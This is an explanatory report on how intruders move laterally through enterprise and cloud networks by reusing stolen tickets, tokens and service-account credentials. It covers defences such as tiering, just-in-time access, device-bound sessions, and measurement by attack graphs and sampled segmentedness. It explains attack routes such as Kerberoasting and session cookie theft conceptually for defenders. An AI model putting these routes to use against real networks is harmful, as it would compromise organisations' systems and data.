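Dunagan and colleagues called this repeated use of logged-in users' identities an identity snowball attack. They traced the method to the first internet worm, and an intruder had used it across several institutions in 2004. But they knew of no earlier work that had measured how far such an attack could spread inside a large enterprise.

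Researchers collected 8.5 days of data in March 2007 from an organisation they did not name, because the data could show an attacker how to break into it. The organisation had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are lists of accounts that share permissions. From these the researchers built an attack graph, a diagram in which a link from one item to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. A machine links to every account that logged in to it. An account links to the groups it belongs to, and both accounts and groups link to the machines on which they have administrator rights. Any path through the graph from one machine to another is therefore a route an intruder could take.

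The researchers randomly picked 1,000 machines that someone had logged in to during the period. From 981 of them, an intruder could have compromised more than 1,000 others. The researchers did not disclose how many more because the figures were confidential.

This calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder who waits will eventually find their tickets. The researchers therefore also tested the assumption most favourable to defenders, that every ticket disappears immediately after login and no login is repeated. Across a sample of 100 starting machines, the median intruder could still reach over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

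The graph records permissions and logins but not firewalls. Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge that segmentation may sometimes prevent a step, so the figure of 981 reflects what identities alone would have allowed. In a divided network, an intruder can take a step only if both the permissions and the firewall allow it. The file server in the example company shows how one widely used machine can meet both conditions.

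### Choosing which permissions to remove

The graph had about 4.5 million links, too many to inspect by hand, and many of them existed because people needed them for work. Heat-ray looks for a small set of links, called a sparsest cut, whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It then proposes the corresponding changes to an administrator, who accepts or rejects them.

The program uses each answer to estimate which other changes would be acceptable. Rejecting a change implies that the organisation values the link more than the security it would gain by removing it. The program compares that link with others on 12 simple features, such as how many accounts and machines connect to each end, and adjusts its estimates before the next round.

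The accepted changes were of four kinds:

- withdrawing permissions that people had kept after changing jobs
- withdrawing administrator rights from very large groups
- stopping powerful accounts from logging in where they did not need to
- rewriting automated scripts that logged in to many machines

In the first round, 9 changes to large groups and 69 to scripts cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 in 1,000 to 453. After ten rounds it was 41, a fall of 96 per cent. By then the program had made 9,000 proposals, which took less than three hours to review, not counting the time to carry out the changes, which would involve consulting the people affected. The researchers calculated the lower figures by deleting links from the graph and counting again, and did not measure the organisation a second time.

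Simpler rules did much worse. Restricting the most powerful accounts to one machine each still left more than three-quarters of the sampled machines as dangerous starting points. Removing administrator rights from 167 large or widely privileged groups left about half, and combining the two rules still left about a quarter. A defender cannot tell from an account's rights and logins alone how many chains run through it, so working down a list of powerful accounts can take a lot of effort on links that matter little.

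Powell's study of another Windows network, with 3,791 systems, suggests that an intruder cannot always reach the whole network from a single machine. Powell first mapped only the local administrator accounts, leaving out the sessions of logged-in users. The average machine led to fewer than three others, and Powell concluded that it was hard to move far by chaining those accounts alone. Blocking remote logins by local accounts reduced the longest chain from five steps to two.

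Powell then added active sessions, which he describes as the main source of credentials for powerful network-wide accounts. The contrast with Heat-ray fits the view that leftover sessions cause much of the damage, though one network's administrators may also have assigned rights more carefully than the other's.

### Attack graphs as a routine tool

Ready-made software can now map these paths. BloodHound, a program released in 2016 with a free community edition, collects permissions and sessions from Active Directory and searches them for paths to the most powerful accounts. Powell noted in 2019 that BloodHound's database was already in the form his analysis needed. SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, reports over 20,000 members in the tool's online community in *State of Attack Path Management* (2025). The tool now also covers certificate services, Microsoft's cloud directory and paths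 between that directory and an on-premises one.

SpecterOps contrasts attack graphs with the access reviews that many organisations already conduct to check who has access to each resource and whether they should. An attack graph also shows that an administrator of a machine can take the identity of anyone logged in to it. SpecterOps reports finding organisations where every ordinary user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never used these rights, but an intruder with any of their accounts could use them immediately.

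The company also sells a commercial version of BloodHound, so it has an interest in presenting such paths as common and serious. Its description of the mechanism agrees with the earlier research, but its anecdotes do not show how many organisations have the problem. Intruders can also use the tool, because Active Directory lets an ordinary account read most of the directory by default. The map therefore gives defenders an advantage only if they remove the paths they find. They also have to repeat this work, because a single new login can create a new path.

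### Service accounts, cloud roles and outside applications

Programs also log in, often with more privileges than any employee. If the example company's nightly backup job opens a full session on each of 190 servers, using one account that administers them all, an intruder on any one server can wait for the job to run, steal the account's credentials and enter the other 189. Dunagan and colleagues proposed a safer arrangement, in which the script uses only a service ticket to create a temporary local account on each machine, performs the task with that account and then deletes it. Converting one existing script took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

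Such service accounts are also vulnerable to password guessing. Any employee can normally request a service ticket for a program registered in Active Directory, which encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. An intruder can copy the ticket and test guesses at the password elsewhere, without causing any failed logins. Liu and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that use of this technique, known as Kerberoasting, rose by almost 600 per cent from 2022 to 2023. A long random password makes the guessing impractical, but these passwords are often years old because people fear that changing them will stop the program.

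Cloud platforms use roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. A virtual machine that hosts a website may have a role that lets it read images from a storage area. The provider supplies the machine with credentials for that role, and an intruder who controls the machine can use them too. Requests made with these credentials go to the provider's management service, so a firewall may block the web server from connecting to the customer database while the server's role still lets it copy the database's backups.

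Single sign-on extends the same problem to web applications. After the employee logs in to a central identity provider, the provider sends each application a signed statement of who she is, and the application usually starts its own session. Closing the central session does not always end the others, so a company that disables a stolen account may also have to cancel that account's sessions in every application.

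Outside applications can have their own access to an employee's accounts. When an employee connects a scheduling service to her calendar, she approves a request and the calendar provider issues the scheduling company an access token, usually under a standard called OAuth. The scheduling company can then read the calendar without her password, sometimes for months. Changing the password may not cancel the token.

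*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review of investigations by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, reports that intruders collected long-lived OAuth tokens and session cookies. They also broke into software suppliers and used keys stored there to enter customers' systems. Traffic using this stolen access runs between the supplier and another cloud service, so it may never pass through the customer's firewall. Access tokens given to AI agents raise the same issue.

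### Trust between directories

Many companies have both an on-premises directory and a cloud one, and a program that copies accounts between them. That program needs permissions in both, so an intruder who controls the server it runs on can use them to move from one directory to the other. Some companies also configure the cloud directory to accept logins that an on-premises server has signed. An intruder who steals the signing key can then produce valid logins for any user the cloud directory trusts that server to identify.

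An intruder can also move from the cloud to the company's own computers. If a cloud service manages the company's laptops, anyone with the right role in that service can install software on them. SpecterOps points out that a single workstation may hold sessions for both the cloud and on-premises directories, so the intruder may not have to attack the link between them.

When many systems share one directory, an intruder who takes control of it can also do more damage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes ransomware groups that target identity services, backups and the systems that manage virtual machines, so that victims cannot recover without paying. Mandiant recommends removing the virtual machine hosts and the backup systems from the main Active Directory, so that an intruder with one compromised identity cannot encrypt everything. Administrators then have to maintain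 separate accounts for those systems, which is less convenient.

### Why a second login factor may not help

A second factor, such as a code from a phone, protects the login but not the session that follows. Most session tokens work for whoever holds them, so an intruder who copies one from an employee's browser can continue her session without knowing her password or having her phone.

The intruder may take the token from the employee's laptop or intercept it with a fake login page. The page passes her password and code to the real site, completes the login and keeps the token that comes back. A security key that checks the site's address prevents the interception, because it will not authenticate her to the wrong site, but someone can still copy the token off her laptop afterwards.

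According to SpecterOps, most systems check a user's location, device and risk level only when they issue a token. Someone who copies the token can then use it from elsewhere, unless the service keeps re-evaluating the session. Defences such as network restrictions can still work after a session begins, although SpecterOps treats them as if they never do. Some applications check the network address again or require the second factor before a sensitive change. Others tie the token to a key that cannot leave the device, or let it expire quickly. These measures make a copied token less useful on another computer, but not on the employee's own laptop.

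### How often intrusions begin with a valid login

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Credential abuse was the first known step in 13 per cent of nearly 20,000 breaches, excluding accidents and misuse by insiders. The most common first step was exploiting software flaws, at 31 per cent. Credential abuse had led the previous year at 22 per cent, but it fell partly because Verizon began listing pretexting, in which an intruder uses a false story to talk someone into helping, as a separate category. Without that change, credential abuse would have been at 16 per cent.

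The figures in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) pool cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance companies. The contributors change from year to year, and this time Verizon also gathered more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns. Some of the remaining fall from 22 to 16 per cent may therefore reflect changes in the cases Verizon collected.

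Mandiant's own investigations in 2025 produced a lower figure. SecurityWeek reports that intruders got in with stolen credentials in 9 per cent of cases and through software exploits in 32 per cent. These percentages cover only investigations in which Mandiant could identify the point of entry, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The SANS Institute suggests that stolen credentials may be under-reported as a starting point, which is plausible because a login with the right password leaves less evidence than an exploit.

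These categories also leave out many cases in which an intruder first tricks someone into giving up a login. Verizon puts phishing at 16 per cent of breaches and pretexting at 6 per cent. If all of those breaches had yielded a login, the total with credential abuse would be about 35 per cent. Liu and colleagues cite an older CrowdStrike claim that 80 per cent of attacks are "identity-driven", but that label covers the use of compromised credentials at any stage of an attack, not only the first.

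Verizon found credential abuse in 39 per cent of breaches. Intruders first got in that way in 13 per cent of breaches. In about 26 per cent, twice as many, they got in some other way and used credentials later. Not all of that later use was lateral movement, but a company that protects only its login page will still miss many of the cases that segmentation is meant to contain.

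## Limiting where an identity can be used

The helpdesk chain worked because the technician's account had access to the file server as well as the laptops, and the server administrator's account had access to every server. A directory can break such a chain by making a machine reject an account even when the password or ticket is genuine.

### Tiering

Tiering divides accounts and machines into levels of sensitivity and blocks logins that cross from one level to another. *Securing Sideways* (Schroder and Park, 2025) describes a version for Active Directory with three levels. Tier 0 holds the identity systems and whatever manages them, Tier 1 holds shared servers, and Tier 2 holds the devices people use. At the example company, these are the 10 identity and management machines, the other 190 servers and the 800 laptops.

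People get a separate account for each tier they work in. A sales representative has one account, in Tier 2. Whoever runs the payroll application has a second account in Tier 1, with administrator rights on the payroll servers only, and a system administrator may have three accounts. Each account has its own username, password and second-factor secret, so a thief who steals one does not get the others. One phone can generate the codes for all of a person's accounts.

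To enforce the tiers, administrators put each tier's machines in a separate container in the directory. They attach to each container a group policy, which is a set of settings that Windows machines fetch from the directory and apply. The policy allows only that tier's accounts to log in. Before turning it on, the company has to remove excess permissions, because an account that can reset a Tier 0 administrator's password is effectively a Tier 0 account, whatever container it is in.

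Schroder and Park concentrate on stopping lower-tier accounts from logging in to higher tiers. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* also stops higher-tier accounts from logging in to lower tiers. Domain administrators, who control the directory, may not log in to ordinary servers or workstations, and server administrators may not log in to workstations. An intruder on a laptop then cannot find a server administrator's ticket there, because no server administrator has ever logged in to it.

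Employees in Tier 2 still have to open files on a Tier 1 server. Tiering allows this because reading a shared folder does not require administrator rights or a login to the server's operating system. The file-sharing port also carries remote administration, so the company has to remove the helpdesk's administrator rights on the file server as well as block the helpdesk's remote desktop logins.

With both restrictions in place, the helpdesk chain goes like this:

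| Step in the chain | Result with tiering |
|---|---|
| Copies the technician's ticket from the sales laptop | Works, because the technician's account and the laptop are both in Tier 2 |
| Enters other laptops as the technician | Works, for the same reason |
| Enters the file server as the technician | Fails, because a Tier 2 account cannot administer a Tier 1 machine |
| Copies the server administrator's ticket from the file server | Works only for an intruder who got in some other way, and yields a Tier 1 ticket |
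| Creates an administrator account on the identity service | Fails, because a Tier 1 ticket carries no rights in Tier 0 |

With tiering, the technician's account loses administrative access to only one of 801 machines, but the intruder needed that machine to reach the identity service. Someone at the helpdesk still needs a Tier 1 account to restore deleted files.

Schroder and Park illustrate their argument with a five-step ransomware attack and conclude that tiering would have kept the intruder in Tier 2. They reached this conclusion by reasoning about a diagram, not by running a trial. The conclusion holds for stolen logins, but a flaw in the file server's software could let an intruder in without a login.

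### What tiering leaves open

An intruder with the technician's ticket can still enter all 800 laptops, encrypt them for ransom and use whatever each employee has open. In Tier 1, an administrator's ticket that works on all 190 servers gives the intruder access to the customer records and payroll, which may be all the intruder wanted. The company can reduce this exposure by giving administrators separate accounts for separate applications, as with payroll.

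Tiering also cannot contain an intruder who takes over Tier 0. Domain controllers, the servers that run the directory, must be able to update credentials in every tier, so someone who controls one can create an account in any tier. Schroder and Park's comparison of the tiers to watertight compartments in a ship therefore holds only for intruders trying to move up from a lower tier.

Defenders therefore need to identify everything that belongs in Tier 0. SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero* (2023) starts from Microsoft's rule that anything that controls an object is a security dependency of that object. The rule covers the hardware a domain controller runs on and any machine that holds a Tier 0 administrator's tickets. At the example company, Tier 0 would have to include any hypervisor that runs the identity machines and any server that can restore them from backup.

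*When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026), written for Microsoft's incident response team, describes an intruder who went from a helpdesk workstation to control of the whole directory in under four hours. The intruder used the organisation's privileged access management server, which stores administrators' passwords and opens their sessions for them.

The post describes a typical route of this kind. The organisation puts the server in Tier 1, but Tier 0 administrators work through it. An intruder with Tier 1 administrator rights takes over the server and waits for a Tier 0 administrator to connect. The intruder may not have to wait, because the server's own account must be able to reset domain administrators' passwords.

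The guarded host that administrators use to reach servers carries the same risk. UgurTGudekli recommends a separate host for each tier, with the password store in Tier 0. Hardening a single shared host is not enough, because whoever administers its tier can turn the protections off. The post doesn't show how common it is to share a host across tiers, since incident responders only see organisations that have had an intrusion.

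### Tiers in a cloud directory

Active Directory tiering was designed for Windows networks on company premises. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* replaces it with a model that also covers cloud services, outside users, and the identities of programs and AI agents. Tier 0 becomes the control plane, meaning the systems that decide who gets access. Tier 1 splits into a management plane, for running systems across the company, and a data and workload plane, for the applications and their data. Tier 2 becomes the general routes people and programs use to reach those applications.

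Microsoft's own descriptions differ slightly. UgurTGudekli matches Tier 1 to the management plane alone and puts the data plane in Tier 2 with user access. A company that adopts the newer names still has to decide how strongly to protect each application.

UgurTGudekli counts the Global Administrators, the Privileged Role Administrators and the Conditional Access policies that govern them as part of the control plane in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. These policies check the account, the device and other circumstances at login. They fill much of the role that group policy has on premises, because an administrator of a cloud service usually logs in to a website instead of a particular server.

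The security consultancy TrustedSec sorts Entra's administrative roles into its own tiers in *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID*. Tier 0 roles control the directory itself, Tier 1 roles control major cloud services, and Tier 2 roles have limited or read-only rights. These tiers do not exactly match Active Directory's, because even Tier 2 consists of administrative roles.

TrustedSec's *Securing Entra ID Administration* advises that Tier 0 accounts exist only in the cloud and require a second factor at every login. An intruder who controls the on-premises directory then cannot gain cloud administrator access by changing the password of a synchronised account.

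### Dedicated machines and unique local passwords

A system administrator who reads mail on the laptop she uses to manage servers may expose her Tier 0 password by opening one malicious attachment. A dedicated administration machine avoids this risk because it has no email or general web browsing. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* says administrators must have separate accounts and workstations for ordinary work, even though this is inconvenient.

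Some companies try to save money by running the administration machine as a virtual machine on an everyday laptop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre ranks this as the least secure of three virtual arrangements, because an intruder on the laptop can record what the administrator types. It is better to run the everyday desktop in a virtual machine elsewhere and open it from the administration machine, so that the administration machine does not run on top of the riskier environment. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Security architecture anti-patterns* calls this browsing down.

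A dedicated machine would not have stopped the helpdesk chain. The thief took the technician's ticket from the sales laptop she was repairing, and the ticket would have been on that laptop whatever computer she had connected from. The thief could have kept using it until it expired.

An intruder can also move between laptops through Windows local administrator accounts, each of which exists only on one machine. If the example company sets the same local password on all 800 laptops, an intruder who copies the password's hash from one can use it to enter the other 799. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes networks with a shared local password as particularly susceptible to this.

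Windows can instead give each machine a random local password, store it in the directory and change it every 30 days by default. A thief can then use a stolen password only on the machine it came from, and only until the next change. But anyone with permission to read the stored passwords can still log in to every machine. Microsoft's incident responders report that they often find this system misconfigured.

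### Two countermeasures on a real network

A company can go further and forbid local accounts from logging in over the network. On the network of 3,791 systems that Powell studied, the ban would have cut the average number of systems reachable from a machine from 2.9 to 1.87, and the longest chain from 5 steps to 2.

The effect varied widely between machines. One machine gave access to 80 others before the restriction and only 3 afterwards. Another also gave access to 80 before but still reached 67 afterwards, because the restriction does not affect access granted through group membership.

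Powell added administrators' sessions to the analysis and, using seven days of logs, found leftover credentials on 362 systems, about a tenth of the network. With these credentials included, and without the ban on local accounts, the average number of reachable systems was 373. Only 35 of about 2,000 workstation administrator accounts could reach any of these sessions, so most of the increase probably came from the 362 systems. How far an intruder could get therefore depended largely on whether they landed on one of those systems.

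Almost all of the highest-level administrators had logged in to machines below their tier. As a result, an intruder on any of 149 machines could take a lower-level administrator's credentials and use them to enter, in one step, a machine that held a domain administrator's credentials.

Powell tested one remedy for this, Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps an administrator's credentials on her own computer during a remote desktop session. When the remote machine needs the credentials, it sends a request back to that computer. With the feature enabled on every system, the average reach fell from 373 to 270, and the number of machines one step from a domain administrator's session fell from 149 to 94.

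But most of the improvement was on servers, and the risk from phishing did not change. An intruder could still reach a domain administrator's session in one step from 78 of 1,877 workstations, about 4 per cent. An intruder who controls the remote machine can also misuse the administrator's session while it is open, even if the credentials are not on that machine.

Powell obtained these figures by removing links from a map of the network, without deploying either measure. Powell warns that the figures are specific to that network and presents the method as the useful result, rather than the numbers.

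### A fresh login at the boundary

Another way to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen ticket is to require a new login, with a second factor, before the ticket can open anything important. Microsoft sells a version of this for Active Directory. A program on the domain controller intercepts requests for tickets to protected services and blocks them unless they come through a client that can first demand a phishing-resistant login.

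A check of this kind on the file server would stop the helpdesk chain there, because the intruder has the technician's ticket but not her security key. But an intruder on a computer whose user has just passed the check can use the service ticket that the domain controller issued until it expires, often for several hours.

The program also has several gaps. It covers Kerberos but not the older login protocol, NTLM, which the company may have to restrict separately. Administrators can exempt users and network addresses. The program starts in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked, and an emergency setting lets all traffic through.

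Microsoft rates the effort of installing it as medium and the effect on users as high. At the example company, administrative services are a more sensible place to start than the file server, because a check on them would affect a handful of staff rather than everyone.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends second-factor checks on the administrator's workstation, the guarded host and the target. It adds that a check on the guarded host does little to protect a cloud service that administrators can also reach from other machines.

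### Privileges for the length of a task

Most administrators hold their rights permanently but use them for a small part of the week. Just-in-time access gives them those rights only when they need them. In Microsoft's version, an administrator signs in from a dedicated machine, using a separate account that has no special rights. She requests a role, may need a colleague's approval, does the work, and loses the role when its time limit expires.

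How much temporary rights reduce the risk depends on the time limit. Suppose a server administrator needs Tier 0 rights for half an hour each working day. If she holds them permanently, a thief with her credentials can use those rights during all 168 hours of the week. With half-hour grants, the rights are active for 2.5 hours, or about 1.5 per cent of the week. The UK's Cabinet Office allows privileged sessions of up to 12 hours. If she requests the maximum every working day, her rights are active for 60 hours, or about 36 per cent of the week.

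Just-in-time access could have stopped the helpdesk chain earlier than tiering. If the technician had received rights on only the sales laptop, for an hour, her ticket would not have given access to any other laptop. The ticket has to expire along with the rights, because a Windows ticket lists the groups its owner belonged to when the directory issued it.

A thief can still wait for an administrator to activate a role and then act through her session. If approval is automatic, the thief may be able to request the role directly. The thief needs only a few minutes to create a new administrator account, which lasts until somebody finds it. Companies also keep emergency accounts with permanent rights in case the approval system fails, and they have to guard these closely.

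*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that permanent permissions make lateral movement easy, because an intruder who takes over a well-connected account needs no further exploit. One of its examples is the theft of data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, in which it says the intruders needed no further privileges. The argument is sound, but it rests on past cases and does not measure how much just-in-time access would have reduced the losses. An account that reads a database all day would also still need its permission all day.

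### Short-lived tokens

Powell notes that, by default, the holder of a ten-hour ticket-granting ticket can keep renewing it for seven days, so a thief who copies one may still be using it days later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests considering placing privileged accounts in Protected Users, a Windows group whose members' tickets last four hours by default and cannot be renewed.

If a token lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. That may be too little time to explore an unfamiliar network, but it is enough to download a customer database if the thief already knows where the database is.

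Many web services issue two tokens, a short-lived one for access and a long-lived one for obtaining replacements. A thief who copies both gains almost as much as from a single long-lived access token. Short lifetimes also make the company more dependent on its identity service. If every token lasts an hour and the service fails for two hours, everybody loses access.

In the helpdesk chain, the intruder copied the technician's ticket on the same day she left it, so a four-hour limit might not have helped. The limit would have made an unattended session much less useful to an intruder who arrived the next morning.

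### Credentials bound to a device

Expiry dates matter less if a copied credential does not work on another computer. Web sessions are the main target here. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that steals the session cookies already in a browser and can also wait for the user to log in to more accounts.

Google's remedy ties the session to a cryptographic key. When the user logs in, Chrome creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip. Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that the website can ask Chrome to prove it has that key during the session. A thief with only the cookie cannot supply the proof, so the stolen copy stops working at the site's next check, which may be a few minutes away depending on how often the site checks.

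According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), DBSC has been on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows since May 2026. Google says it reduces the risk of session theft even when the device has malware. But malware that remains on the device can still act through its browser for as long as the session and the infection last.

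Other websites have to add support before their users benefit. The feature also does not protect Windows tickets or tokens held by outside companies, so it would not have affected the helpdesk chain.

### A separate identity for each service

Programs often have more access than they need because it's easier to set up one powerful account than many limited ones. The example company could replace its all-powerful backup account with a separate identity for each server, allowed only to send that server's data to the backup system. An intruder who steals one of these identities can't use it to access the other 189 servers.

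In *Microsegmentation Needs to Isolate All Lateral Movement*, Hathaway (2023) argues that because service accounts behave predictably, each should work only in the applications that need it. Hathaway wrote this for a company that sells such controls, but the reasoning is sound, because a backup program, unlike an employee, almost never has a good reason to open an unfamiliar server.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping service accounts out of the built-in administrator groups and, where possible, using managed accounts, whose passwords Windows sets and changes itself. It also advises against running ongoing tasks under an administrator's account, such as the disk check that kept the server administrator's session open on the file server. With a separate service for restoring deleted files, the technician would not have needed administrator rights on that server, and the chain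 would have stopped a step earlier.

An attacker who takes over a service can still do whatever the service does. For example, an attacker who takes over a service that restores files can read those files. Because services run unattended, often with credentials that nobody changes, the attacker may have months to use those credentials.

### Costs and workarounds

Schroder and Park write that tiering requires setup time, hardware, maintenance and changes to business processes. It adds fairly few accounts. If five people at the example company administer servers, they need ten more accounts in total, plus one or two dedicated machines each. Most of the other staff would notice no difference.

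The larger cost is labour. Staff have to review the permissions of every user and group, then test applications that may expect administrator rights or unrestricted network access. They also have to put new users, machines and software into the right tier, or the separation slowly breaks down.

Support also becomes slower. A technician who traces a laptop fault to a server has to change accounts, and perhaps computers, or hand the problem to a colleague. If using a role requires approval, someone has to be available to give it when a server fails at night.

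If the company puts off some of this work, it will have to do it at a worse time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that intruders had acquired high-level privileges in most of the government network compromises its parent agency responded to. Responders commonly recommend building a secure administration environment after a serious intrusion, when the work can delay the rest of the clean-up.

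The more serious objection is that busy people work around controls. An administrator with three accounts may use the same password for all of them, request a role for the longest permitted time, or put an account in a higher tier's group to finish an urgent job. The administrators on Powell's network who logged in below their tier may have had good reasons each time, but their logins left 149 machines one step from a domain administrator's session.

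Technical enforcement deals with part of this. A login policy blocks a Tier 0 account from signing in to a laptop, however urgent the job is, and a security key leaves no password to reuse. However, the administrators inconvenienced by the policy can often change it. Microsoft suggests tracking the share of privileged actions that come from dedicated machines and the share that go through approval instead of relying on permanent rights. If either share falls, people are probably bypassing the controls.

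## Measuring an intruder's possible reach

A company can measure how much its network zones and login restrictions limit an intruder by drawing a graph in which each machine is a point and each permitted connection between two machines is a line. It can then count the machines an intruder could reach.

### The share of closed pairs

The simplest measure is the share of all pairs of machines that policy forbids to connect directly. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, calls this share segmentedness. In a network of n machines, each machine can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If policy permits |E| of them to connect, segmentedness is

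S = 1 − |E| / (n(n − 1)/2)

S is the chance that two machines picked at random cannot connect directly, so it is 0 in a completely flat network and 1 in a network where no machine may connect to any other. A pair counts as open if policy permits any connection between the two machines, on any port and started by either machine. Because direction doesn't matter, the example company's 1,000 machines form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, half the number of source-and-destination routes that its firewall rules have to cover.

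Suppose the company puts its laptops, servers and identity machines in three zones and leaves each zone open inside. Every laptop may reach 20 of the 190 servers, and every machine may reach the 10 identity machines. The permitted pairs are then:

- 319,600 between laptops
- 17,955 between servers
- 45 between identity machines
- 16,000 between laptops and the 20 servers
- 9,900 between the identity machines and all the others

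These add up to 363,500, so S is about 0.27. The firewalls between the zones have closed only about a quarter of the pairs, because most of the company's machines are laptops, which all share one zone. The company could next block laptops from connecting to one another, and then split the 190 servers into 19 groups of 10, with no connections between groups.

| Design | Permitted pairs | Segmentedness | Direct neighbours of an average machine |
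|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 499,500 | 0 | 999 |
| Three zones, open inside | 363,500 | 0.27 | 727 |
| Laptops also blocked from one another | 43,900 | 0.91 | 88 |
| Servers also split into 19 groups | 26,800 | 0.95 | 54 |

With |E| permitted pairs among n machines, the average number of neighbours is 2|E|/n, because each pair gives a neighbour to two machines. The number varies widely between machines. In the strictest design, a laptop has 30 neighbours and most servers have 19, but each of the 20 servers that laptops use has 819 and each identity machine has 999.

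A network with only 5 per cent of its pairs open may still be workable. Dube examined a public set of traffic records that Cisco collected from company networks over several days. In the five busiest networks, between 1.7 and 10.2 per cent of pairs exchanged any traffic, and in most of the others the share was well below 5 per cent. A few days of records will miss rare connections, but these suggest that a flat network leaves open many connections that nobody uses.

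### Estimating segmentedness from 97 pairs

Few companies have a complete list of what their firewalls, cloud controls and host policies permit in combination. Dube proposes estimating segmentedness by sampling, as pollsters do. A tester picks pairs of machines at random, tries to connect one to the other, and records the share of attempts that succeed.

Let F = 1 − S be the true share of open pairs. Each random test finds an open pair with probability F. Over M tests, the share found open has a mean of F and a standard deviation of √(F(1 − F)/M). In about 95 per cent of samples, that share will lie within 1.96 standard deviations of F.

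Nobody knows F beforehand, but F(1 − F) is never larger than 1/4, the value it has when half the pairs are open. The margin of error is therefore at most 1.96/(2√M). For a margin of 0.1, √M has to be at least 9.8 and M at least 96.04, which rounds up to 97 tests.

The margin of error does not depend on the number of machines. A network of 100,000 machines has about 10,000 times as many pairs as a network of 1,000, but 97 tests give the same margin in both. Similarly, a poll in a large country needs no more respondents than a poll in a small one. This holds only if every pair has the same chance of being selected.

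A margin of 0.1 is wide, but it is the worst case. At the example company's value of 0.95, the margin would be about 0.045. Halving the worst-case margin to 0.05 takes 385 tests, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 9,604.

Dube suggests repeating the 97 tests every quarter and treats a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 as a sign that controls have weakened. Yet two samples of that size would differ by that much about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. With 385 tests each quarter, chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

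The result also depends on what counts as a successful connection. Dube suggests testing each pair with a ping, which checks whether a machine responds, and with attempts on the standard ports for web pages and name lookups. A pair is open if any of these tests succeeds. At the example company, the tests could record an analyst's laptop and the customer database as a closed pair, because the database uses port 5432, which they don't try. They would also miss pairs that are open only for remote control or file sharing, which are especially useful to an intruder. A company that uses the method should add the ports that matter on its network and keep the list fixed, so that results from different quarters remain comparable.

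The tester can sample only from machines the company knows about. Forgotten machines may well have the loosest rules, so an incomplete inventory can make a network look better segmented than it is. The attempts can also set off intrusion alarms, so Dube advises arranging them with the security team.

To check the method, Dube drew 1,000 samples from each of several simulated networks and from the five Cisco networks. The average estimates closely matched the true shares. This confirms that the sampling works, but it does not show whether networks with a higher score suffer smaller breaches.

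### When every tested pair is closed

If none of the 97 pairs connects, the usual formula gives an estimate of S = 1 with a margin of error of zero. That margin is wrong, because a sample can miss a few open pairs. If 3 per cent of pairs were open, 97 random tests would still have a 0.97⁹⁷, or about 5 per cent, chance of missing them all. The tests therefore support the claim that no more than about 3 per cent of pairs are open, which at the example company is about 15,000 pairs.

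Dube gets a tighter limit of 1.5 per cent by combining the tests with an assumption that about 1 per cent of pairs are open in a typical well-segmented network. The assumption affects the limit as much as 98 more tests that all found closed pairs would, so it supplies about half of the apparent evidence. Dube gives a limit of about 3 per cent if the assumed share is 2 per cent, but the paper's formula yields about 2.

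Even within the tighter limit, a dangerous mistake can go undetected. If an administrator accidentally lets all 800 laptops reach the payroll server, that opens 800 of the 499,500 pairs, and 97 random tests have about an 86 per cent chance of missing all of them. Random sampling can estimate how open a network is overall, but a company has to deliberately test each of the few connections that would do the most harm.

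### What the score leaves out

Segmentedness gives every pair the same weight. At the example company, one host firewall policy that blocks laptops from one another raises the score from 0.27 to 0.91. Splitting the servers into 19 groups protects the customer records but takes far more work and adds only about 0.03, so a manager whose bonus depended on the score would have little reason to do it.

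The score also ignores movement in more than one step. In the strictest design, a machine has 54 direct neighbours on average, but any two machines are still at most two steps apart, because both may connect to the identity machines. An intruder who can take over any machine they reach could get from any laptop to any other machine through the identity service.

That somewhat overstates the danger, because an intruder who has taken over an identity machine already controls the company and hardly needs the second step. It is more informative to leave out the identity machines and follow connections only in the direction that the laptops and servers open them.

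The intruder's reach then depends on how the 20 servers that laptops use are distributed among the 19 groups. If they fill two groups, an intruder on a laptop can reach only those 20 servers. If every group contains at least one of them, the intruder can reach all 190 servers in two steps. Policy permits 26,800 pairs in both cases, so the score is 0.95 for each.

The company should therefore keep the servers that laptops use in groups of their own. This is harder with real applications, because a web server in one group may need a database in another, and each such connection extends the chain.

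Dube acknowledges that the score does not reflect chains or the arrangement of connections, but accepts this because the score is easy to explain and estimate. Other graph measures, such as modularity, do reflect arrangement. Modularity compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. Such measures are much harder to estimate from a small sample.

### Measures that follow chains

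*A Graph Analytic Metric for Mitigating Advanced Persistent Threat* (2013), an early attempt to score chains, rates a machine by the likelihood that an intruder can reach it from an arbitrary other machine. Each identity machine at the example company would get the highest possible rating.

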